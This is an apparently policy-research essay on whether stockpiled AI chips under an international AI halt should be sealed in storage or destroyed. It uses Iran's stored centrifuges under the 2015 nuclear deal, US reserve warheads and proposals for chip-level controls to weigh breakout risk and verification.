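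The factor of 600 is probably too high. One reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week for the result, however many chips they own. Greenblatt's formula also implies a smaller effect, with 10,000 times as much computing speeding up research about 63-fold if labour is held constant. AI systems doing the research would add labour and raise that figure. Even a 63-fold speed-up would reduce a year to about six days, so the objection would still hold if the factor were much lower than 600.

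The plan's authors knew of the problem before they published. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, describes part of their answer, a threat they call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the other. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The survey also includes a reply about secret projects, which argues that anyone using illegal chips would find it hard to stay undetected.

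Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need several days to confirm a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new models elsewhere. It might also defend its data centres with troops. The most serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. The attack would also have to cover much of the modern economy, because factories and robots could soon replace destroyed chips.

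As an alternative, Forethought suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would struggle to remove a huge fleet once their economies depended on it. However, better methods can leak to secret projects, and every improvement would also make sealed chips more powerful. The freeze itself would keep the stockpile's relative value from falling, because its owner could not add newer chips.

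Under Plan A, countries keep some chips in reserve. Forethought notes that the threat of destruction does not cover this "cold storage". In 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's total computing power and China has 20 per cent. But the reserves are divided as computing power was before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

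If the reserves were only as large as the world's stock of chips before the deal, they would hold about a ten-thousandth of the total in 2040. That share would be negligible unless the data centres were gone, in which case the reserves would be almost all that was left. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, because doing so would leave it far behind. An unused stockpile of ten-year-old chips could thus weaken the deterrent on which the plan depends.

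## Centrifuges and warheads kept in reserve

The reserves in Plan A are hypothetical, but governments have kept nuclear equipment in reserve for decades. Iran put thousands of uranium centrifuges into monitored storage under a 2015 agreement, and five years later it was again running about a thousand centrifuges of the best stored model. The United States keeps spare warheads, which lose tritium, an essential ingredient, at a known rate.

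### What Iran put into storage

A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier and much more common uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Power stations need a few per cent, and most bombs need about 90 per cent. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so Iran connects them in groups of about 170, called cascades.

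In May 2015 Iran had 15,420 centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1, at its main plant at Natanz, according to Lewis's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*. Natanz also had 1,008 of a newer model, the IR-2m, which does the work of four or five IR-1s. Another 2,710 IR-1s were at Fordow, a smaller plant built deep underground.

That July, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal's *Annex I* limited Natanz to 5,060 working IR-1s for ten years. Iran had to remove the other machines and store them in Hall B there, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor them continuously. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran stored about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms. Pipework, valves and the electronics that control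 the machines' speed went into the same hall.

The negotiators left nearly all the surplus centrifuges intact, although they knew how to disable equipment permanently. They had Iran fill the core vessel of an unfinished reactor with concrete and inject epoxy resin into the pipes of one cascade at the pilot plant, a smaller test facility at Natanz.

When a working IR-1 failed, Iran could replace it with a stored one after the IAEA had confirmed the failure, but it could not build new IR-1s until the stock of spares fell to 500. Each replacement therefore shrank the reserve, whereas routine replacement under the MIRI draft for AI chips could enlarge it. The stored IR-2ms did not serve as spares. Iran's long-term plan, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes at length, was to take them out of storage from the eleventh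 year of the deal and use them to expand production.

### How negotiators arrived at one year

Breakout time for Iran meant the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. In its simplest form, the calculation is

breakout time = work needed / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, estimates that producing one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units, and that each IR-1 centrifuge provides 0.75 to 1 unit a year. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would need 12 to 16 months to produce enough material for one bomb.

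Uranium that Iran had already enriched would shorten its breakout time because part of the work would be done, so the deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas form. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* concludes that the two limits together kept Iran more than a year from enough material for one bomb. Former US officials cited in the Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) thought building the weapon might take about another year. An AI breakout has no equivalent of that extra year if the finished training run is the prohibited result.

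The Institute for Science and International Security points out that the one-year figure also assumed the stored IR-2ms, about a tenth of the machines in storage, would stay there. The Institute thought Iran would probably reinstall them during a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) reached a similar result. It estimated breakout time at six to seven months if Iran brought back only its IR-2m centrifuges. Also restoring 4,100 older IR-1s that had been running at Natanz before the deal would shorten that by only about a month, to five to six months.

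### The 45-day claim and the actual pace

In July 2016 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said the country could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, thought this plausible. In *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, he noted that the piping, cooling systems and electronics were in storage with the machines, and that Iranian technicians had already made and installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. The foundation opposed the nuclear deal, so it had a reason to stress how easily Iran could reverse it. Salehi also had a reason to exaggerate, because a credible threat to restore enrichment capacity discouraged the other parties from leaving the deal.

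The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits a year later, starting with equipment that was already in place. In November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the deal had let it keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges installed. A year after that, it began returning IR-2ms to the main plant at Natanz, starting with a cascade from the pilot plant.

In a letter of 2 December 2020, Iran announced three more cascades (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2020). Iran later raised the planned total to six. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) covers the work up to 7 March. Later counts come from Shafaq News' *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says*, the Reuters correspondent Murphy, Voûte and Lincy's *Beyond the IR-1* (2021), and an Arms Control Association fact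 sheet (2022).

| Date | IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 174 in use | IAEA |
| 30 January 2021 | 348 in use | IAEA |
| 7 March 2021 | 522 in use, 174 more installed | IAEA |
| 31 March 2021 | 696 in use | Shafaq News |
| 21 April 2021 | Up to 1,044 installed, some of them in use | Murphy |
| August 2021 | 1,044 installed, about 870 in use | Voûte and Lincy |
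| November 2021 | 1,044 in use | Arms Control Association |

Iran installed five cascades, or 870 machines, in the 140 days between the letter of 2 December and 21 April, about six machines a day. The work sped up towards the end. In the 45 days from 7 March to 21 April, Iran finished the fifth IR-2m cascade, installed the sixth and added up to 348 centrifuges of another advanced model, the IR-4, for a total of at most about 700 machines. Salehi's promise would have required about 4,100 IR-1s at Natanz alone, roughly six times as many.

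This doesn't prove Salehi wrong, because Iran was not racing to build a bomb. It announced its steps in advance, and the Arms Control Association interpreted them as measured pressure for sanctions relief. A government attempting a breakout would use more crews and work through the night.

Iran also didn't need all its old machines to recover its capacity at Natanz. An IR-2m is commonly estimated to have 4.1 times the output of an IR-1, so 1,044 IR-2ms equal about 4,300 IR-1s. Added to the 5,060 IR-1s still running, they gave Natanz slightly more capacity than it had used before the deal. Iran needed only a quarter as many machines as it had given up there, although it took about a year to get all of them enriching.

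The machines' condition after storage is harder to judge, because neither the IAEA nor Voûte and Lincy identify which of the IR-2ms came out of storage and which, if any, were new. Under the deal, Iran had stored 1,172 IR-2ms, 1,008 from the main plant and 164 from the pilot plant. If Iran built no others, at least 89 per cent of these worked after about five years. That would fit the more optimistic of the survival cases for chips, but nobody outside Iran can check whether it built more. The counts also leave out machines that failed at restart, and they don't show whether the working machines had lost any output. Most of the stored IR-2ms had never enriched uranium, so they were close to new when they went into storage.

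The monitoring worked as intended in that other governments knew what was happening within weeks, but they had no agreed way to stop it.

### The argument for destroying the advanced machines

By early 2022, diplomats were close to restoring the deal, and Iran had far more advanced centrifuges than in 2015. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) estimated that if Iran could again store its surplus centrifuges, its breakout time would be 6.5 months, including three weeks to take them out of storage and reinstall them. The time would fall to 4.8 months if Iran first completed the expansion it had announced. Misztal and Ruhe wrote the paper for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which had called the original agreement "untenable".

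Both figures are slightly too high by the paper's own numbers. The steps in the longer estimate add up to 26.2 weeks, or 6.0 calendar months, and those in the shorter one add up to 4.4 months. Misztal and Ruhe seem to have treated a month as four weeks.

The three-week estimate for reinstallation also assumes very fast work. Iran would have to install about 146 machines a day, compared with roughly 15 a day in its fastest documented period. Slower installation would lengthen the breakout estimate, but by less than the full delay, because each cascade could start enriching as soon as it was ready.

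Their count of the machines that Iran would have had to store in February 2022 shows why they cared about the newer models:

| Model | Machines to be stored | Capacity, IR-1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1,212 | 1,212 |
| IR-2m | 1,024 | 4,198 |
| IR-4 | 502 | 1,857 |
| IR-6 | 330 | 1,914 |
| Total | 3,068 | 9,181 |

The three advanced models made up 60 per cent of the stored machines but 87 per cent of the stored capacity, so an inspector who counted machines would have missed most of the difference between a harmless store and a dangerous one. The MIRI draft avoids this problem for AI chips by counting them in H100-equivalents.

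Misztal and Ruhe wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them abroad. They argued that Iran could reinstall a small number of efficient machines faster than a large number of IR-1s, and that its engineers had learned from running the advanced models. By their figures, Iran would have had the capacity of 14,241 IR-1s with everything reinstalled, including the 5,060 left running, and 6,272 without the advanced models. They estimated that enrichment would take 21 weeks at the full capacity. Scaled roughly to the smaller capacity, it would have taken about 48 weeks, and the five weeks needed for the other steps would have brought breakout time back to about a year.

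The Institute for Science and International Security, founded by former weapons inspector David Albright, came to much the same view. It expected a breakout time of only five to six months if Iran mothballed its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. The Institute has often criticised the deal's limits as too weak.

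The Arms Control Association (2021), which wanted both countries to return to the deal, was less worried about storage. It wrote in a fact sheet that Iran could dismantle and store the machines fairly easily, but that the knowledge it had gained from them was "not reversible". The Association expected this knowledge to have only a slight effect on the twelve-month breakout time, since the IAEA would immediately detect any attempt to take the machines out of storage.

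This disagreement is partly due to timing. The Arms Control Association based its judgement on a relatively small number of machines, when Iran was running 348 IR-2ms at Natanz. A year later, Iran had more than 1,800 advanced centrifuges enriching uranium. Early detection also doesn't slow a breakout, so it addresses the concern raised by a six-month estimate only if other governments can act within that time.

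Whichever side is right about storage, a country that has learned to build and run a good centrifuge can build more, so destroying its existing ones delays it only by the time needed to replace them. Iran made its own centrifuges, but most governments that own AI chips cannot make more. If those chips were destroyed, their engineers would still know how to run a large cluster but would not have the chips to do it.

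### Iran's programme in 2026

The talks failed, and nobody tested a second round of storage. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026. An interim agreement followed in June and left the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under the draft terms.

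Those talks have not produced a settlement. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reports that Iran later sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands.

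Bombing destroyed Iranian centrifuges, which the negotiators of 2015 had chosen not to do, but inspectors lost track of what was left. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) found that in mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Governments that planned to bomb a sealed stockpile of AI chips in an emergency could face a similar problem. Some crates might survive or be moved beforehand, and the owner would have little reason to let anyone count them.

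### Why better methods don't help an old centrifuge

Physics sets the amount of work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium. It was the same 5,000 separative work units when IR-1s came out of Hall B in 2021 as when they went in five years earlier. Iranian engineers had designed better centrifuges in the meantime, but those designs did not improve the old machines. Obsolescence therefore worked roughly as the case for storage assumes, and the IR-1s became a smaller and smaller part of the breakout problem.

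The work needed to train an AI model shrinks as researchers find better training methods. If the enrichment work needed for a bomb had fallen 1.3-fold a year, the rate assumed earlier for AI under a fairly effective research ban, it would have dropped to only about 360 units after ten years. The 5,060 IR-1s that negotiators left running could then have produced the material in less than a month, so the deal's main limit would have become almost useless even if Iran had installed no extra machines.

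Iran's stock of enriched uranium is the closest nuclear parallel to an improved algorithm. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with enough 20 per cent uranium needs far fewer centrifuges for the last step. The JCPOA dealt with this by capping the stock, which inspectors could weigh. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure how much a government knows about training AI models.

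Stored centrifuges also take longer than stored chips to produce a result once they are running again. In the 2022 estimate, reinstalling the centrifuges took three weeks and enrichment took 21 weeks, so most of the warning time came after they were reinstalled. A training run on a large stockpile of H100s might take only days or weeks, so nearly all the delay would have to come from restarting the chips.

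### US warheads kept as a hedge

The US government openly calls its reserve warheads a hedge. The term dates from a 1994 review of nuclear policy, when officials were reducing the deployed force but wanted to be able to rebuild it if relations with Russia worsened. They later also stressed that one type of warhead could replace another that developed a fault. The government put the whole stockpile at 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, and roughly half were not deployed.

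Arms control treaties have generally allowed countries to keep warheads in reserve. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but did not require either country to destroy any. Both could take warheads off their missiles and put them in storage.

Stored warheads age at a predictable rate. Modern US warheads rely on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to reach their intended explosive power. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5 per cent of it decays each year. A sealed supply falls to 75 per cent of its original amount after five years, 57 per cent after ten and 32 per cent after twenty. Storage conditions cannot slow this decay, so technicians have to replace the gas every few years to keep a warhead ready.

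The government stores some of its reserve warheads at depots in an inactive state, with the tritium removed because it is scarce and expensive. To return one to service, it has to supply fresh tritium, replace other limited-life parts, and move the warhead to a base that has a missile or aircraft to carry it. An inactive warhead is therefore a less immediate threat than a deployed one, but a much greater threat than a dismantled one.

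In the late 1980s some American arms control specialists proposed using the decay of tritium to disarm. If both superpowers stopped making it, they argued, their arsenals would have to shrink by about 5 per cent a year. The United States did stop in 1988, when safety problems closed its last production reactor. But it was retiring thousands of warheads at the time, and it used the tritium recovered from them to supply the rest. It started making tritium again in 2003, in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. Even predictable and unavoidable ageing did not make the reserve harmless, because the owner could still maintain it. The owner of sealed AI chips could similarly use parts from dead servers to complete others.

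Tritium would still be more useful to an inspector than anything in an AI chip, because every warhead needs it and few facilities in the world can produce it in quantity. The server parts that run down as predictably as tritium, such as the coin cell and the backup batteries, are cheap and easy to buy. Chips that needed regular authorisation, as in Plan A, would expire in a similar way, but the H100s already in data centres were not built to require it.

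Warheads filled with tritium in the same year lose it at the same rate, so without maintenance the whole batch becomes unreliable at about the same time. Stored chips instead fail one by one, and the rest still run at full speed.

Research can make an old warhead somewhat more useful, since a more accurate missile is more likely to destroy a hardened target, but there is little to gain if the missile is already accurate. Better algorithms can get more out of stored chips, with no obvious limit of this kind. After ten years untouched, a warhead needs fresh tritium before anyone can rely on it, but a stockpile of H100s that had lost almost half its chips could still be more capable than when inspectors sealed it.

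## The hedge value of old chips and the choices between storage and destruction

Hedge value is what a party gains from keeping chips in case the agreement fails or ends, or another party breaks it. It differs from resale value, which is what a buyer would pay for the chips now, and from value in permitted use, which is what the chips could earn by running approved models. A sealed chip earns nothing and its owner cannot freely sell it, so the owner keeps it mainly for its hedge value.

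While new chips are on sale, their price limits how much an old stockpile can be worth as a hedge. In 2025, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If operations per dollar kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the same computing power would cost about $58 million ten years later. Keeping the old chips would then save the owner at most that amount, plus the wait for delivery. If nobody would sell the owner new chips, this limit would disappear, and the owner might value the stockpile at far more than it originally paid.

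### Why a party would keep its chips

The most serious reason to keep old chips is fear of cheating. If one country secretly resumes AI development, the others may want to resume too, and they will need chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The response window is the time the follower would need to catch up in secret, minus any delay before the leader's response takes effect. In the paper's main example, the window must be at least 6.89 months, or deterring a cheat would take more monitoring than the agreement is worth. The window starts at 12 months, shrinks as computing power grows, and falls below that minimum after 18.9 months.

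A slow restart would use up much of that window. If the leader could respond only with sealed chips that took three months to restart, the window would initially be nine months long. Rough interpolation from Gan's figures suggests that it would become too short after about seven months instead of 18.9. The figures are illustrative and assume that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, which a halt to chip production would prevent. Still, sealed chips are good insurance only if the owner can restart them quickly, which also makes them more dangerous.

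A party may also want to resume work as soon as the agreement ends. After five years in storage, 90 per cent of its chips would still work in the better of the two illustrative survival cases, and 70 per cent in the worse one. It could start with the working chips while it waited for factories to deliver more.

Sealed chips can also serve as spares. If a fleet of 100,000 working accelerators lost 4 per cent a year, it would need about 4,000 replacements annually, so a reserve of 20,000 would last between four and five years. The need for spares justifies a modest reserve of the same model, which would shrink as the owner used it, but not a second sealed fleet as large as the first.

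The MIRI draft would remove most of the hedge value of stored chips for a country that left the agreement legally. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the coalition's leaders or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues admit that such requirements are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under these terms, a sealed stockpile would be useful to its owner only if the whole agreement collapsed or the owner defied it.

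### The symmetry problem

A government that responds to a rival's breakout has to restart its chips, run experiments and train a model, just as the rival does. If its old chips are too weak to matter in a breakout, they are also too weak to serve as insurance against one. The ageing and obsolescence that would make storage safe would also remove this insurance value, which is the main reason for storing the chips.

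In the worse survival case, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 21.5 days after ten years in storage. That makes them useful insurance if the owner needs a model of that size, and a serious breakout risk for the same reason. If chip production had doubled every year, the same stockpile would be less than 0.1 per cent of the owner's computing power. Destroying it would then barely reduce the owner's security or benefit other countries.

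Stored chips help a country that cheats somewhat more than one that responds, because the cheater chooses when to start. Suppose two countries have identical stockpiles and each needs 80 days to restart its chips and train a model. If one starts in secret and the other notices after 30 days, the second finishes 30 days after the first. It would need a larger or faster stockpile to catch up. A reserve can therefore be strong enough for a surprise breakout but too weak to protect its owner, which is a further argument against storage.

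### Civilian use, equal stocks and political acceptance

Old chips can still do civilian work. An A100, for example, can run a modest model for a hospital. Defenders of storage could argue that this makes old chips worth keeping, since they would be of no use for a breakout. But chips can do civilian work only while they are running, which is a reason to keep them in monitored data centres with slow links rather than in storage. A sealed chip would have to be released first, and by then a new chip would probably do the same work more cheaply unless production had stopped. If production had stopped, the old chips would matter for a breakout as well.

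Gan's results count against another reply, that equal stocks reassure both sides because each knows the other can respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If both countries destroyed equal reserves, the balance would stay the same and both would have more time to react.

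Equal reserves offer some protection against hidden chips. Suppose one of two countries has concealed 20,000 accelerators. If each also has 100,000 in storage, the cheating country's advantage is only 120,000 to 100,000, but if both have destroyed all the chips they declared, it has the only ones left. Governments that doubted each other's declarations would have good reason to keep a reserve until inspectors had accounted for nearly all the chips.

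The most persuasive reply is that an owner who would refuse to have its chips destroyed may agree to have them sealed in storage, and they can still be destroyed later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Storage also postpones part of the cost of compensating owners. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes but must compensate the owner, and companies would presumably demand more for destroyed chips than for idle ones.

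An owner that keeps chips as insurance will be least willing to give them up when relations are bad, which is when other countries would most want them destroyed. By then, better training methods would also let the same chips train more capable models. Negotiators who see storage as a step towards destruction should therefore agree on a destruction date at the start.

### When only one side can make chips

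Destroying equal numbers of chips has unequal effects if only one country can replace them. Suppose two countries have 100,000 sealed accelerators each, and one has factories that could make 20,000 a year. The agreement collapses after ten years, when 86 per cent of the stored chips still work. A year later, the country with factories has 106,000 working chips and the other has 86,000. If both had destroyed their stockpiles, the country with factories would have 20,000 and the other would have none.

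The country without chip factories would probably refuse to destroy its chips unless the other country also closed its factories or let it keep a small reserve. China is somewhere between a country with factories and one without. Scher and colleagues point out that it has an emerging supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips.

In Gan's model, a weaker follower takes longer to catch up, so the leader has more time to respond and the agreement lasts longer. This inequality would make the leader more secure but give the follower a reason to refuse. A small reserve of chips for the follower, held in a third country and released only if the leader resumed production, might satisfy both. But the follower would have to trust the host to hand the chips over in a crisis.

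### Older chips without built-in controls

Some proposals rely on controls built into new chips, which leaves governments to deal with older chips by other means. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one such design, flexHEG, which adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. This processor could prove to inspectors what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work.

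Aarne and Petrie expect that even if governments made the device compulsory, large stocks of recent chips would still lack it, and they list stockpiling such chips as one way to defeat the system. They propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their data-centre chips, and the threshold for registration could be fairly low because a registry costs little to run. Inspectors would make random visits to check that each owner still had its chips and had not built them into a powerful undeclared cluster. They hope governments could then recall some of the chips and fit them with the device.

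They think the census could cover nearly all the chips, since relatively few companies own most of them. They concede that nobody could conclusively rule out secret government data centres.

One proposal for flexHEG chips would be awkward to apply to a stockpile. Each chip would log when it was on and off, and its owner would have to explain any time it spent switched off, because somebody could secretly tamper with it then. A chip in storage would be off for years, so inspectors would need unbroken seals or camera records for the whole period, or would have to examine the chip for tampering before its release.

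Aarne and Petrie worry less than Scher and colleagues about small amounts of old hardware. They argue that better training methods also help whoever has the most computing power, and that this actor can use the most capable models to defend against weaker ones. Controlling the most advanced systems of the day would then be enough. This argument works while development continues. Under a halt, the most advanced permitted systems stop improving, and someone with old chips and better methods could overtake them.

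*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that measures outside the chip, such as monitoring its power supply and network traffic, might verify hardware that lacks built-in security. It also concludes that as the facility needed for a dangerous system gets smaller, controlling known chips remains feasible but finding hidden ones becomes intractable. This favours destroying old chips while inspectors still know where they are. If a government emptied a sealed warehouse and scattered the chips among small sites, inspectors might never find them all.

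### Options between storage and destruction

Negotiators could also combine storage with partial destruction or make stored chips harder to restart. The effects in this table are rough estimates for a stockpile of about 100,000 accelerators of each type.

| Option | Effect on breakout time | Cost to the owner | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the newest chips first | Adds about eight days to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | High | Only by obtaining new chips |
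| Destroy old capacity for each new chip | Adds nothing at first, but prevents a build-up | Low | Only by obtaining more chips |
| Set an expiry date for storage | Adds nothing until the date, then as much as destruction | Low until the date | Yes, until the date |
| Store accelerator modules apart from their servers | Adds weeks or months, more if they are abroad | Moderate | Yes |
| Remove firmware or keys | Adds days if the owner has copies, perhaps much more if not | Low | Yes, with copies or the maker's help |

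The first estimate assumes a stockpile of 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B200s. Together they could complete the run in about 3.5 days at half their theoretical 8-bit speed. Destroying the B200s would lengthen the run to 11.6 days, compared with 5.1 days if the H100s were destroyed instead. The owner would prefer to give up the H100s, which are worth less. For a system that needed a hundred times as much computing, destroying the B200s would add more than two years.

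A rule that retires old chips as new ones arrive has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. According to Scher and colleagues, its parties declared their large warships, agreed to notify each other when they replaced one, and scrapped dozens of ships that the treaty listed by name. An AI agreement would have to match old chips to new ones by computing power instead of by number, because new chips are several times as fast as the ones they replace. Retiring chips this way is the easiest option to defend, since owners give up a chip only when they have a replacement.

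An expiry date might tempt the owner to break out just before it loses the chips. Destroying a fifth of the stockpile each year would avoid that sudden loss. It would also show other countries early whether the owner meant to comply.

Storing processors apart from their boards is difficult because unsoldering the packages would damage some and resoldering them would damage more, so in practice inspectors would remove the whole accelerator module from the server. If refitting each module took two hours, 100 technicians would need 250 days to reinstall 100,000 modules, but 1,000 technicians would need only 25. Scher and colleagues mention placing AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. That would delay a breakout much more than a second warehouse in the owner's territory.

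Erasing firmware achieves little if the owner has a copy. If only the manufacturer held the missing firmware or keys, its government would gain power over everyone else's stockpile, which a rival is unlikely to accept. A lock that required regular permission from several countries for a chip to keep running would be better, but H100s were built without one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that this kind of control probably requires manufacturers to harden chips during production, and that a version able to resist a determined adversary may be difficult to design. Unplugging the chips is much easier to verify, with cameras or physical inspections.

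### Poor storage as slow destruction

A country might claim to have melted its chips but secretly divert them from the destruction site. To prevent this, inspectors could watch the process and leave surveillance equipment running. Alternatively, Baker suggests that a compulsory storage period before destruction could help ensure that the chips were unusable or obsolete by then. He does not say how long this period should be or how quickly chips decay.

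The evidence on storage suggests that most chips would remain usable for at least ten years, even in a hot, humid warehouse, and obsolete chips could still train a dangerous model.

Negotiators would have little reason to speed up the damage with months of extreme heat and humidity. A country that would agree to that could crush its chips instead, which takes seconds and leaves visible proof.

Inspectors could not rely on neglect to disable the chips. They would have to plan for the largest share that could plausibly survive, because some batches would last much longer than others and the owner could secretly run dehumidifiers or repair failed boards. The MIRI draft requires certified destruction and would not count decay as destruction. An agreement could still forbid climate control in the warehouse at almost no cost, but it should not assume that the ban would shrink the stockpile.

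### Dismantling chips and their supply chain

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how countries could verifiably dismantle data centres, chips or chip production to lengthen breakout times. It adds that if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist, breakout could be very quick even with few chips, so countries might have to delete those systems too. Verifying the deletion looks difficult, because a copy of a model fits on a few drives.

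Some readers of Plan A have argued for dismantling both the chips and the industry that makes them. One proposal aims to answer the usual objection to a long halt, which is that it will eventually break down and the race will resume at full speed. China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They would also destroy the equipment that makes those machines and disperse the engineers so that their shared knowledge was lost. Governments would then have to watch only for new factories, which the proposal's supporters consider easier than policing research. The supporters accept that the plan would cause a huge stock market crash and that compensating the companies would be expensive.

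A reply in the same discussion said the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned about secret projects. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage because the permitted fleets are so much larger, though the same chips might be decisive in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, a secret project could have made its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

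A sealed reserve of 100,000 chips would create the same danger even though it would not be hidden, so governments that closed chip factories would have much more reason to destroy their reserves too.

A milder version would stop the production of lithography machines, shut down the existing ones over some years and let the world's stock of chips wear out. This would be slow, because at a failure rate of 4 per cent a year, half the chips would still work after 17 years. Sealed chips would last longer, and owners could use them to replace the ones that failed.

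### How the length of the agreement changes the choice

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Past treaties have also varied in length. According to Finke, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms had a 15-year term with five-year extensions, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years.

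Finke's paper is about how such agreements end, but its timetable also affects the choice between storage and destruction. Over five years, storage has clear advantages for the owner. Most chips should survive, and replacing the computing power of 100,000 H100s would still cost about $430 million if prices followed their recent trend. Finke also expects governments to raise the limit on computing in steps, and they could release sealed chips in batches as they did.

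The case for destruction gets stronger the longer the agreement lasts. If the yearly risk were constant and consistent with Plan A's reported estimate, a deal would have a 28 per cent chance of failing or being seriously impaired within five years and a 73 per cent chance within twenty. Better methods would keep increasing what the sealed chips could do, while, if factories were still running, keeping the chips would save their owner less and less money.

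Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving the treaty, based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. This is meant to let members stay ahead of an outside country that has acquired the chips and started to build. A member with complete machines sealed in their racks would not have to build anything, and could spend those four months hiring technicians and buying spare parts. A large stockpile would therefore make a short notice period much riskier, unless the treaty made departing members surrender their chips, as the MIRI draft does.

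A known end date creates a similar problem. Finke expects developers to use the last part of the term to prepare if they are confident that nobody will renew the agreement. One compromise would be to seal the chips for the first five years and make their destruction a condition of any longer renewal. But a government that valued its reserve would then have a reason to vote against renewal. Destroying part of the stockpile every year from the start would weaken that incentive, because less of the reserve would be left by the time of the vote.
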